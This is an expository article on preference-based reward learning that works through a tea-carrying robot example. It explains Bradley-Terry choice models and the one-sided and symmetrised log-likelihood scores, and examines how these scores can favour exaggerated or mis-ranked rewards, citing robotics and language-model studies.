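# Log-likelihood of predicted human choices as a measure of agreement between reward functions

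## Learning a reward from people's choices

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from the person's choices between options. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A good result is hard to define in terms of the robot's sensor readings, yet almost anyone can watch two attempts and point to the better one. The system uses many such judgements to estimate a rule that scores behaviour, and further training then produces behaviour that scores highly. Chatbot developers apply the same method to written answers. The method depends on the estimated scores agreeing with what the person wants, and a common test of that agreement is how much probability the scores give to the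 person's choices.

### Rewards, trajectories and queries

A reward function gives each behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In robotics the behaviour is usually a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations the robot passes through and actions it takes in one complete run. The reward function typically scores each step, and the trajectory's reward is the sum of these scores. A policy is the rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, or the probability of each action. A query is a set of options, usually two trajectories, from which a person picks the best.

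Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, set up the problem in the usual way, assuming that a true reward exists, that only the person knows it, and that the person prefers trajectories with more of it. The system must use queries and the person's answers to produce a learned reward, which is its estimate of the true one.

Suppose a robot carries a full cup of tea across a kitchen. In trajectory A it arrives without spilling, in B it spills a little, and in C it drops the cup. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. These trajectories allow three queries (A or B, B or C, A or C). The system receives only the person's choice in each query, not the rewards.

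If a person always picked the trajectory with the higher reward, their choices would reveal only the order of the three trajectories. But people hesitate over close calls, and two people can answer the same query differently. To learn from such answers, the system needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how rewards determine the probability of each choice.

### The Bradley-Terry model

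Nearly everyone in the field starts from the same choice model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams and players. For two trajectories with rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that the person picks A is

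$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of beta times the gap in reward between the two options. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If beta is 1, the person in the kitchen example picks A over B with probability 0.73, because the gap is 1. The gap between B and C is also 1, so they pick B over C with the same probability. The gap between A and C is 2, so they pick A over C with probability 0.88.

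Beta sets how noisy the choices are. At beta 0 every answer is a coin flip, and at beta 3 the same person would pick A over B about 95 times in 100. Choice data alone is not enough to determine both beta and the size of the rewards, since doubling beta has the same effect as doubling every gap between rewards. Many researchers therefore set beta to 1, so the size of the learned rewards also reflects how noisy the choices are. Adding a constant to all the rewards also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so rewards of 12, 11 and 10 are equivalent to 2, 1 and 0.

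Christiano and colleagues compare the model with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Three trajectories have three pairwise choice probabilities, but the model determines all three from only two independent differences in reward. If a person chooses A over B with probability 0.73 and B over C with probability 0.73, then under the model they must choose A over C with probability 0.88. No set of rewards can fit a person who tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

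*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows how the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula can come from differences between annotators. Suppose each option has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each option and picks the one with the higher total, without any further noise. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a slightly different curve, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. A probability of 0.73 then means that 73 in 100 annotators in the population prefer A. Sun and colleagues note that one can also derive the same formula from a single judge whose answers vary, so the formula alone does not determine which explanation is correct.

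### Fitting rewards by likelihood

A choice model gives the probability of a person's answers under any candidate reward. This probability is the candidate's likelihood. Suppose the person answers all three queries and picks A over B, B over C and A over C. If the answers are independent given the reward, the likelihood is the product of their three probabilities. For the true reward it is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.47. A reward that gives all three trajectories the same number makes the probability of each answer 0.5, so its likelihood is 0.125. A reward that reverses the order, with 0 for A and 2 for C, has a likelihood below 0.01.

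Products of thousands of probabilities become too small to handle, so researchers use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of the true reward here is −0.31 − 0.31 − 0.13 = −0.75, compared with −2.08 for the flat reward and −4.75 for the reversed one. Log-likelihoods of choices are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean that the reward predicts the choices better.

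Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the reward function with the highest log-likelihood. In practice, a computer starts with initial rewards and adjusts them a little at a time. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain the adjustment as a response to surprise. If the current rewards give A a 0.73 chance of beating B and the person picks A, A's reward rises by an amount proportional to 0.27, the difference between 1 and the predicted probability. If the person picks B, A's reward falls by an amount proportional to 0.73. B's reward moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

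With only three answers, though, this search never reaches a best fit. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 give the same answers a likelihood of 0.76, and rewards of 20, 10 and 0 push it above 0.999. Because the person never picked the worse trajectory, widening the gaps always raises the likelihood. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957, that a finite best fit exists only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group contains an option that was chosen over one in the other. Occasional "wrong" answers are therefore useful. If 100 people answered each query and split 73 to 27, 73 to 27 and 88 to 12, the best fit would have gaps very close to the true ones.

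### Keeping a posterior over rewards

The Bayesian alternative assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing a single best one. It starts from a prior, which is the probability of each candidate before any answers come in, and multiplies each prior probability by the candidate's likelihood. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each candidate is given the answers.

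If the three candidates from above (true, flat and reversed) start out equally plausible, their probabilities after the single answer "A over B" are 49%, 33% and 18%. After all three answers, they are 78%, 21% and 1%. A maximum-likelihood fit would not show the 21% probability that remains on the flat reward. A prior that treats enormous rewards as implausible also keeps the fitted rewards from growing without limit. A common shortcut is to use only the reward at the posterior's peak. With a bell-shaped prior, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood plus a penalty on large rewards.

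A posterior over three candidates takes little computation, but a neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and the posterior would have to cover all their combinations. To avoid this, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty in only a small number of directions in which the network can vary, and update it by Bayes' rule after each answer. Posteriors are particularly useful to roboticists because a system that tracks its own uncertainty can ask better questions.

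### Reward models for language models

Christiano and colleagues brought the maximum-likelihood approach to large neural networks. Their annotators compared one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. One network learned a reward from the comparisons while another learned a policy that maximised the reward, and the annotators then compared new clips of that policy. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

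For language models, a text response takes the place of the trajectory. A person sees a prompt and two responses and marks one as better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the Bradley-Terry version as the canonical reward model. Developers take a trained language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number, the reward, usually read off at the last token (word or word fragment) of the response. They then minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

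$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Beta does not appear because it is set to 1. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. These are the terms of the kitchen example with their signs reversed. Machine-learning papers often call this loss the cross-entropy loss, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) lists a dozen works in robotics, games and language modelling that minimise it.

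This recipe is still current. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) treats it as the standard and proposes a change to it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. For mathematics and similar tasks, developers also train reward models on labels of "correct" and "incorrect", without comparing responses. But likelihood under Bradley-Terry is the default when the target is what people prefer.

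In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, unlike a team in a sports league, which plays many games. Sun and colleagues contrast such datasets with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by public vote, where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. One comparison per response is too little data to estimate a separate score for each, so the network has to learn which features of a text are associated with being chosen and apply this to texts that no annotator has seen.

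### What it can mean for two rewards to agree

A learned reward will almost never have exactly the same values as the true one, and it does not need to. Ellis and colleagues argue that the two need only be equivalent for the task at hand, and people use "equivalent" in at least three different senses.

Two rewards can imply the same choice probabilities on every query, which at a fixed beta requires every reward gap between options to be the same. More loosely, they can rank the options in the same order regardless of the gaps, or agree only on which option is best. The table compares the true reward in the kitchen example with three learned rewards, all at beta 1.

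| Reward for A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (true) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | A, B, C | A |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | A, B, C | A |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.88 | A, B, C | A |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.73 | A, C, B | A |

If two rewards give the same choice probabilities, they also rank the options compared in the same order, because an option has a better than even chance of being chosen exactly when its reward is higher. Rewards that give the same ranking also give the same best option. However, the same ranking doesn't guarantee the same choice probabilities. The reward 2, 1.9, 0 ranks the trajectories correctly but treats a small spill as almost no fault. Nor does the same best option guarantee the same ranking. The reward 2, 0, 1 still rates the perfect delivery highest but rates a dropped cup above a few spilled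 drops.

Ranking the options correctly is enough when the system can take the top one. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get this order right, since its job is to identify the good response. But a correct ranking can fail when the outcome of an action is uncertain, because a policy then produces a mixture of trajectories and its value is an average. Suppose the robot has two policies. A cautious one always ends in B, and a bold one ends in A 60% of the time and in C 40% of the time. Under the true reward, the bold policy is worth 1.2 on average and the cautious one 1, so the bold policy is better. Under a learned reward of 2, 1.9, 0, which ranks the trajectories correctly, the bold policy is still worth 1.2 but the cautious one is worth 1.9, so the learned reward favors the wrong policy.

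In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that noisy choices can carry more information than perfect ones. Choices made without error reveal only the order of the trajectories, however many queries the person answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the worse option more often when the gap in reward is small, so the frequency of errors reveals the size of the gap. With unlimited answers, the system could recover every gap between the trajectories, and these gaps determine the best policy even when outcomes are uncertain. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

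## Scoring a reward by how well it predicts choices

Researchers also use likelihood to test a reward after fitting it. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 fit the three kitchen answers almost perfectly, but that shows little because they were fitted to those same answers. So researchers hold back some of the person's answers, fit the reward to the rest, and check how much probability the learned reward gives to the held-back answers.

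### The one-sided score

Take n test queries, and let $c_i$ be the option that the person chose in query $Q_i$. The one-sided score of a learned reward $\hat r$ is the average log-probability of these choices:

$$S(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid Q_i, \hat r)$$

Some papers report the total log-likelihood instead of the average per query. With natural logarithms, a reward that gives every option the same number has an average score of −0.69 on two-option queries, since each choice has probability 0.5. A perfect score of 0 would require a probability of 1 for every choice. Raising e to the power of the average score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the person's choices, so a score of −0.30 corresponds to 0.74. Confident errors lower the score sharply, since a learned reward that gives probability 0.01 to the option the person picked scores −4.6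 on that query, nearly seven times as far below 0 as a reward that gives it probability 0.5.

The score is one-sided because it uses one reward to predict choices and the other only to generate them. A researcher who has both rewards can swap their roles and add the two results to get the symmetrised score.

### Real answers and simulated answers

With a real person, the recorded choices are the only evidence of the true reward. In a simulation, the researcher invents a true reward, hides it from the learning system and computes the answers from it. With hard labels, the simulated person always picks the option whose true reward is higher. With soft labels, each option counts in proportion to its choice probability under the true reward. If the true reward gives A a probability of p and the learned reward gives it $\hat p$, the query contributes

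$$p \log \hat p + (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

The table scores four learned rewards on the three kitchen queries, with 2, 1, 0 as the true reward and beta at 1.

| Learned reward for A, B, C | Score, hard labels | Score, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (true) | −0.25 | −0.51 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | −0.30 | −0.56 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.00 | −2.59 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

With soft labels, no reward can score higher than the true one, which gets −0.51 rather than 0 because the simulated choices are uncertain. With hard labels, the exaggerated reward 20, 10, 0 beats the true reward because the simulated person never makes a surprising choice. A real person's answers are closer to soft labels. Each answer is a single choice, but if the person follows the choice model, surprising choices occur over many queries about as often as their probabilities imply.

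Both versions appear in robotics. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated person's noiseless answer to every test query, which amounts to hard labels. Bıyık's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), averages over the person's possible responses, weighted by probability, and over all possible queries, weighted equally.

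### One reward or a whole posterior

Several methods can turn a posterior over rewards into one score. In the kitchen example, the posterior after the single answer "A over B" gives 49% to the true reward, 33% to the flat one and 18% to the reversed one. Suppose the two test answers are "B over C" and "A over C".

| What the researcher averages over the posterior | Total score on both answers |
|---|---|
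| The log-probabilities | −1.29 |
| The probabilities, separately for each query | −1.04 |
| The rewards, scoring the single averaged reward | −0.98 |
| The probability of getting both answers right | −0.91 |

The rows differ only in the order of the steps. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so averaging log-probabilities gives the lowest result. The reversed reward gives "A over C" a probability of only 0.12, whose logarithm is −2.13. Averaging the probabilities first reduces the effect of the 0.12 by combining it with higher probabilities before the logarithm is taken. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result in the first row can never exceed any of the others.

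Bıyık's thesis averages the probabilities separately for each query. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) averages the probability of the whole test set and takes one logarithm at the end, as in the last row. This is equivalent to updating the posterior after each test answer. Before any test answers, the posterior gives "A over C" a probability of 0.62. The answer "B over C" then shifts weight towards the true reward, and this probability rises to 0.71. The joint score is higher here because the two test answers support the same candidate. If they supported different candidates, it could be lower than the query-by-query score. Comparing two papers' scores therefore means little unless both averaged in the same order.

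### Use in robotics and language modelling

Roboticists were using the score by 2020. Bıyık and colleagues tested whether a flexible reward model, called a Gaussian process, would learn preferences better than the usual weighted sum of features. A Gaussian process has no fixed list of weights to compare with the true ones, but the two models can be compared by their predictions. The researchers simulated two tasks, one with a car and one with a robot that knocks a falling capsule into a basket. For both, they reported average log-likelihood along with accuracy, which is the share of queries on which the learned reward ranks the chosen option higher.

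They kept only test trajectories that differed from one another by more than a minimum distance. Random actions mostly make the car creep back and forth and the robot miss the capsule, so a random test set would largely compare dull trajectories with each other. They also warn that with too large a test sample, random questions would look about as good as carefully chosen ones. In their study with real people, ten participants taught a robot a version of mini-golf and answered only five test queries each. For that study they reported accuracy and ratings but no log-likelihood.

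Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, applied the score to real human labels. Their method, BAL-PM, selects which pairs of summaries people should label next, favouring pairs that the reward model is uncertain about and whose prompts differ from those already in the training set. The reward model was an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, and it averaged the networks' probabilities to predict each choice. The researchers added labels in batches, up to a total of about 24,000, and after each batch computed the average log-likelihood of 50,719 held-out comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

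BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same score. On 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a type of text absent from the training data, it needed 68% fewer. With larger base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, it needed 32% and 31% fewer labels on the Reddit posts.

The number of labels saved is much easier to interpret than the underlying scores. On the Reddit test, the scores lie within a few hundredths of −0.62, not far above the −0.69 of a coin flip. They are better than they look, because annotators of such data typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, and even a perfect model of answers that split 70 to 30 would score −0.61. However, the 33% figure refers to the labels needed to predict choices. Melo and colleagues leave testing how the learned models perform when used to train a language model to future work.

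Researchers still use the score. Zhou and Biyik use it to compare their method with other ways of tracking uncertainty, mostly on answers simulated from the rewards that come with robotics benchmarks. They also train policies on the learned rewards as a separate check. On crowd-sourced human labels, none of their methods for choosing questions did better than choosing at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) instead judges reward models by accuracy and by best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

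### The case for the score and its rivals

Much of the score's appeal is that developers can compute it with almost no extra work. Maximum-likelihood training, as in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), already maximises it on the training data, so developers can also compute it on held-out answers and use the result to choose settings. Wilde and colleagues tried 20 noise levels for their model of human answers on three pilot participants and kept the level with the best held-out score. Melo and colleagues use the score to decide when to stop training.

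The alternatives need more information. In an appendix, Wilde and colleagues compare the log-likelihood with two other measures, cosine similarity and relative reward. Cosine similarity applies when both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. With learned weights $\hat w$ and true weights $w^*$, it is

$$\frac{\hat w \cdot w^*}{\lVert \hat w \rVert \, \lVert w^* \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward depends on spilled tea and time taken, with true weights of −2 and −1 and learned weights of −1 and −2. The cosine similarity is then 0.8. It does not depend on any set of test queries, which Wilde and colleagues consider a strength, but it does not directly measure how well the robot will behave. The error in the weights is harmless if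 the fastest route also spills the least, but if hurrying causes spills, the robot will spill tea to save time.

Relative reward measures the behaviour that a learned reward produces. The robot plans the best trajectory under the learned reward, and the researcher divides that trajectory's true reward by the true reward of the best possible one. A value of 1 means that errors in the learned reward did not make the trajectory any worse. Regret is the corresponding difference, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues tried a method that picks questions to rule out mistakes that would lose a lot of reward. After 20 answers given on a slider, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights was only about 0.75, yet the relative reward was 1.0. The measure's main weakness is that it holds only for the scenarios in which the robot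 plans.

The same question-picking method did badly on log-likelihood, and it scored below choosing questions at random when the simulated answers had little noise. Wilde and colleagues explain that the method looks for trajectories close to the best one, so the system learns little about how mediocre trajectories compare. The randomly generated test queries can contain many comparisons between mediocre trajectories.

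Cosine similarity and relative reward both require the true reward, so researchers can compute them only in simulation. The log-likelihood requires only a person's answers, which Wilde and colleagues call its "key advantage". They also admit that the measure is "indirect". It lacks the plain meaning of relative reward, and noise in people's answers shifts it, so they consider it more suitable for comparing methods. Its scale also depends on the form of the answers. Assigning equal probability to every possible answer scores −0.69 per query with two options, −3.04 on a slider with 21 positions, and −6.58 when people rank six trajectories, as in one study in Bıyık's thesis.

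The thesis also shows that the log-likelihood can save work. In that study, the answers come from several people with different rewards, and the system has to learn all the rewards from the mixed data. To compute the log-likelihood, Bıyık doesn't have to match each learned reward to the right person, as he does to measure the error in the weights. He also doesn't have to train policies by reinforcement learning, as he does to measure how well the learned rewards work in practice.

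Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, give a different reason for preferring the log-likelihood to regret. They write that their focus is "reward learning, not reward optimization", so the performance of a policy trained on the learned reward is not a suitable measure. This is partly right, because a policy can fail when the reward is wrong or when the training went badly, and we can't tell which from regret alone. But their argument only defines the scope of their paper, and is no reason to expect that a reward which predicts choices well will also produce good behaviour.

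Zhao and Jun also object that regret-like measures depend only on the best response. If a prompt has three responses, a reward model that identifies the best one has zero regret, even if it cannot tell the second-best from the worst. They think a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the responses. If they are right, researchers should test reward models on all kinds of pairs, but accuracy would work as well for this as log-likelihood.

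### Better predictions without better ratings

Wilde and colleagues also used the score in two small studies with people. Participants taught a robot to serve a drink by comparing videos of its movements, drawn from a set of 120 trajectories. The trajectories differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the movement and how the robot dealt with a pan in front of it. For some questions, participants chose one trajectory or answered "about equal". For others, they moved a slider with 21 positions to show how strongly they preferred one. The system picked questions at random or by how much information the answers were expected to provide.

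Each participant answered 10 queries per method. They then watched the trajectory that scored highest under the resulting reward and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. Their answers to 10 more randomly generated slider queries served as the test set.

| Study | Answers and questions | Total log-likelihood | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people | Slider, informative questions | −29.7 | 4.2 |
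| 18 people | Slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people | Choices, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 people | Slider, informative questions | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 people | Choices, informative questions | −46.0 | 4.2 |

When questions were picked the same way, sliders raised the total score over choices by 15 in the first study and 17 in the second (p < 0.001 for both). Slider trajectories were rated 0.3 lower than choice trajectories in the first study and 0.3 higher in the second, but neither difference was significant. Participants found choices easier to give than slider answers.

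Wilde and colleagues suspect that 10 queries of either type were enough to find a trajectory people liked, since the average ratings were already around 4. The ratings cover only the robot's top trajectory, whereas the test queries also include pairs of trajectories that nobody would want the robot to carry out. Wilde and colleagues argue that predicting choices between such pairs is still valuable in applications such as modelling how people behave.

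The test set consisted entirely of slider answers, which might have favoured rewards learned from sliders. To check this, Wilde and colleagues rescored the first study on three slider answers and three choices per person, using rewards learned from only seven queries. Rewards learned from sliders still did better (p < 0.05), but half of the new test set was slider answers, so this only partly rules out the bias.

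The totals are hard to interpret. If they are natural logarithms of probabilities over the slider positions, giving all 21 positions equal probability would score −30.4 on 10 queries. The best method in each study scored barely higher, and rewards learned from choices scored far lower. Those rewards may still have predicted which trajectory people preferred, since the exact slider position is much harder to predict. Wilde and colleagues suspect that their model of how people use the slider is inaccurate.

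The difference in scores was large and each participant tried every method in their study, so even studies this small can establish it. The studies are too small to establish that the ratings were equal, because the average ratings have standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. If we treat the two averages in the second study as independent, the data are consistent with sliders being rated anywhere from 0.4 points lower to 1.0 points higher on the five-point scale. The studies also don't show that prediction and satisfaction are unrelated. In the first study, picking informative slider questions instead of random ones improved the score and raised the average rating from 3.6 to 4.2, with p at about 0.05. Wilde and colleagues think a more complex task may be needed to show whether slider answers lead to behaviour that people like better.

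## The symmetrised score and what it rewards

The symmetrised score adds the one-sided scores in both directions, so it also measures how probable the choices implied by the learned reward are under the true reward. Ellis and colleagues define it for a question-selection method that compares pairs of candidate rewards when it is unknown which candidate is closest to the truth.

### Adding the two directions

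Take two rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and a query set $\mathcal{Q}$. The definition uses hard labels, so each reward has to predict the option that the other ranks higher:

$$g(R_1,R_2)=\sum_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\log P(\text{option in } Q \text{ with the higher } R_2 \mid Q, R_1)$$

$$f(R_1,R_2)=g(R_1,R_2)+g(R_2,R_1)$$

Here g is the one-sided score and f the symmetrised one. Both are sums over the query set, unlike the averages in the earlier tables, so a larger query set gives a lower score. Ellis and colleagues recommend queries that represent the setting where the learned reward will be used. If people judge a simulated robot but the reward will guide a real one, the query set should contain trajectories of the real robot.

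Each direction alone ignores how strongly one of the rewards prefers its choice, because hard labels record only which trajectory that reward prefers. Suppose the true reward puts one trajectory 10 points above another, and the learned reward puts it 0.1 points below. At beta 1, the learned reward gives the person's choice a probability of 0.475, so the query contributes −0.74 to the one-sided score. It would contribute the same amount if the true gap were only 0.1. A nearly indifferent learned reward can therefore be wrong about something the person cares about a great deal and lower the score very little. In the other direction, the true reward gives the learned reward's choice a log-probability of −10, so the sum of the two directions reflects how serious the mistake is.

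The reverse direction also misses some errors, because it depends on the learned reward only through its ranking. In the kitchen example, it gives a learned reward of 2, 1.9, 0 the same score as the true reward of 2, 1, 0.

Nielsen (2013), in *On the symmetrical Kullback-Leibler Jeffreys centroids*, argues that a one-directional measure suits comparing a hidden truth with an estimate of it, but a symmetric measure is better when the things compared all play the same role. This supports symmetrising in the question-picking method, where the two candidate rewards play the same role. The case is weaker when the aim is to judge a finished reward, because a learned reward and the true one play different roles.

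### A closed form for pairs

Ellis and colleagues leave the score as a sum of log-probabilities. For queries with two options, simple algebra puts it in a form that is easier to interpret. The derivation and figures below are based on their definition but do not appear in their paper.

Let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the absolute values of the two rewards' gaps on a query, both nonzero. If both rewards rank the options the same way, the query contributes $\log\sigma(\beta d_1)+\log\sigma(\beta d_2)$. If they rank them oppositely, each reward is scored on the option it ranks lower, and the query contributes $\log\sigma(-\beta d_1)+\log\sigma(-\beta d_2)$.

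Since $\sigma(-x)=e^{-x}\sigma(x)$, we have $\log\sigma(-x)=\log\sigma(x)-x$. An opposite ranking therefore contributes the same as an agreeing one, minus $\beta(d_1+d_2)$. Summing over all the queries gives

$$f(R_1,R_2)=\sum_{Q}\big[\log\sigma(\beta d_1)+\log\sigma(\beta d_2)\big]\;-\;\beta\!\!\sum_{\substack{Q\text{ ranked}\\ \text{oppositely}}}\!\!(d_1+d_2)$$

The first sum measures each reward's confidence in its own choices, which is the log-probability it gives to the options it ranks higher. Confidence is always below 0 and approaches 0 as the gaps grow. The second sum is a penalty for disagreement. For each pair the rewards rank oppositely, the penalty is beta times the sum of the two gaps.

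When we compare several learned rewards with a fixed true reward $R_1$, the one-sided score of each learned reward is its confidence minus beta times its own gaps on the pairs it gets wrong. Symmetrising adds the true reward's confidence, which is the same for every candidate, and subtracts beta times the true gaps on those pairs. The true gap is what the person loses by getting the worse option. The only change to the comparison of candidates is therefore an added penalty for each ranking mistake, proportional to the person's loss, and this is an improvement.

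The symmetrised score can differ widely between two learned rewards that predict almost the same choices. Suppose a learned reward ranks the three kitchen trajectories correctly but is almost flat, with gaps of a millionth of a point. It scores −2.83 against the true reward. If its order is reversed, the score drops to −6.83, because the true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 now count as penalties. Both versions predict nearly even odds on every query, and a person could not supply enough choice data to distinguish them.

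### Rewards that outscore the true one

When two rewards rank every pair the same way, the penalty disappears and the score is the sum of their confidences. No remaining term compares $d_1$ with $d_2$, so the score does not measure whether the two rewards give the same choice probabilities, and widening the learned reward's gaps always raises the score.

The table gives the scores of six learned rewards on the three kitchen queries, with beta at 1 and a true reward of 2, 1, 0. The symmetrised score is the sum of the two unrounded one-sided scores.

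| Learned reward for A, B, C | Learned predicts true choices | True predicts learned choices | Symmetrised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | −0.10 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| 20, 19, 0 | −0.31 | −0.75 | −1.07 |
| 2, 1, 0 (true) | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.51 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | −1.26 | −0.75 | −2.01 |
| 3, 3.2, −3 | −0.80 | −1.75 | −2.56 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | −1.89 | −0.75 | −2.64 |

The true reward scores lower against itself (−1.51) than against a reward three times its size (−0.85). It has no best match, because multiplying the gaps by ever larger numbers keeps raising the score towards −0.75 without reaching it.

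A reward that exaggerates unevenly can also score higher than the true reward. The reward 20, 19, 0 does, even though it makes a small spill a twentieth as bad as a dropped cup, while the true reward makes it half as bad. Under the true reward, the bold policy, which delivers perfectly 60% of the time and otherwise drops the cup, is better than the cautious policy, which always spills a little. Under 20, 19, 0, the cautious policy is better, with an expected reward of 19 compared with 12.

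In their introduction, Ellis and colleagues sum up their log-likelihood measure as the question "does the reward choose the same query answer with the same probability?" This is right about the same answer, since the penalty in the closed form punishes different answers, but wrong about the same probability. Their definition of the score is accurate. It says that two rewards align if the predictions of one get high probabilities under the other, which does not require both rewards to give an answer the same probability.

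They also remark that f becomes 0 once the candidate rewards are equivalent, and that more queries then no longer help. This holds for a measure of whether two rewards rank trajectories alike, but not for the log-likelihood. Two identical rewards score −1.51 on the kitchen queries and would score differently on queries with wider or narrower gaps, so a symmetrised score alone can't show that two rewards agree.

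Their argument for the question-picking method also makes an assumption, which they call mild, that the reward that aligns best with the true one gives people's answers roughly the same probabilities as the true reward does. Under the hard-label score, this holds only if the true reward's choices are already close to certain, since the score always favours larger gaps.

In their experiments, Ellis and colleagues set beta so that about 95% of the simulated answers match the reward. Suppose every query had exactly a 95% chance of a matching answer, and that the score used the same beta. The true reward would then score −0.10 per query against itself, and unlimited exaggeration could raise this only to −0.05. Even the smallest mistake, in which the learned reward rates the wrong option only slightly higher, would lower the score by 3.6 points, as much as exaggeration could raise it on 70 other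 queries. The score would then work much like a check on rankings. Real query sets mix wide and narrow reward gaps, though, and most of the unexpected answers come from the narrow ones, where exaggeration raises the score more and mistakes lower it less.

Exaggeration also requires candidates that can differ in size. In one of Ellis and colleagues' simulations, the reward is minus the distance between a feeding robot's spoon and an unknown goal position, so the learned reward can't be tripled. For weighted sums of features, requiring every set of weights to have the same length reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that in every query one trajectory spills three drops fewer and arrives one second sooner, and that the true reward subtracts 0.6 points per drop and 0.8 per second. The gap between the trajectories is then 2.6, and the true reward scores −0.14 per query against itself.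 A reward that subtracts 1 point per drop and gives time no weight has weights of the same length but a gap of 3, and it scores −0.12 against the true reward. It scores higher because these trajectories differ more in spills than in time.

### When a wrong favourite wins

The reward 3, 3.2, −3 in the table has a different error, which is that it rates a small spill slightly above a perfect delivery. A robot that maximised it would spill a little tea every time. It also implies that a person would almost certainly choose either outcome over dropping the cup.

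The spill-favouring reward gets a one-sided score of −0.80, which is better than the −1.26 for 1, 0.5, 0, the true reward at half its size. The half-size reward ranks every pair correctly but loses points on all three queries because its predictions are uncertain. The spill-favouring reward loses 0.80 on the pair it gets wrong and almost nothing on the other two.

Symmetrising the score corrects this. The spill-favouring reward ranks A and B in the wrong order, and the true gap between them is 1, so it loses one more point than the half-size reward. It now scores lower, at −2.56 against −2.01 for the half-size reward.

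But the correction shifts the comparison by only one point, however uncertain the competing reward's predictions are. If the true reward is scaled down to a tenth of its size, its one-sided score falls to −1.89, which is 1.08 below that of the spill-favouring reward. The correction is then too small to close the gap, and the spill-favouring reward again scores higher, at −2.56 against −2.64. The two scores are equal when the true reward is scaled to about 0.15 times its size.

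Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so the robot would act the same with rewards half or a tenth the size. In practice, a learned reward can easily come out too small, for instance when answers are few and a prior or penalty favours small rewards. The symmetrised score would then rank a reward that is correct except for its scale below a larger one with the wrong best option.

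### Hard and soft labels

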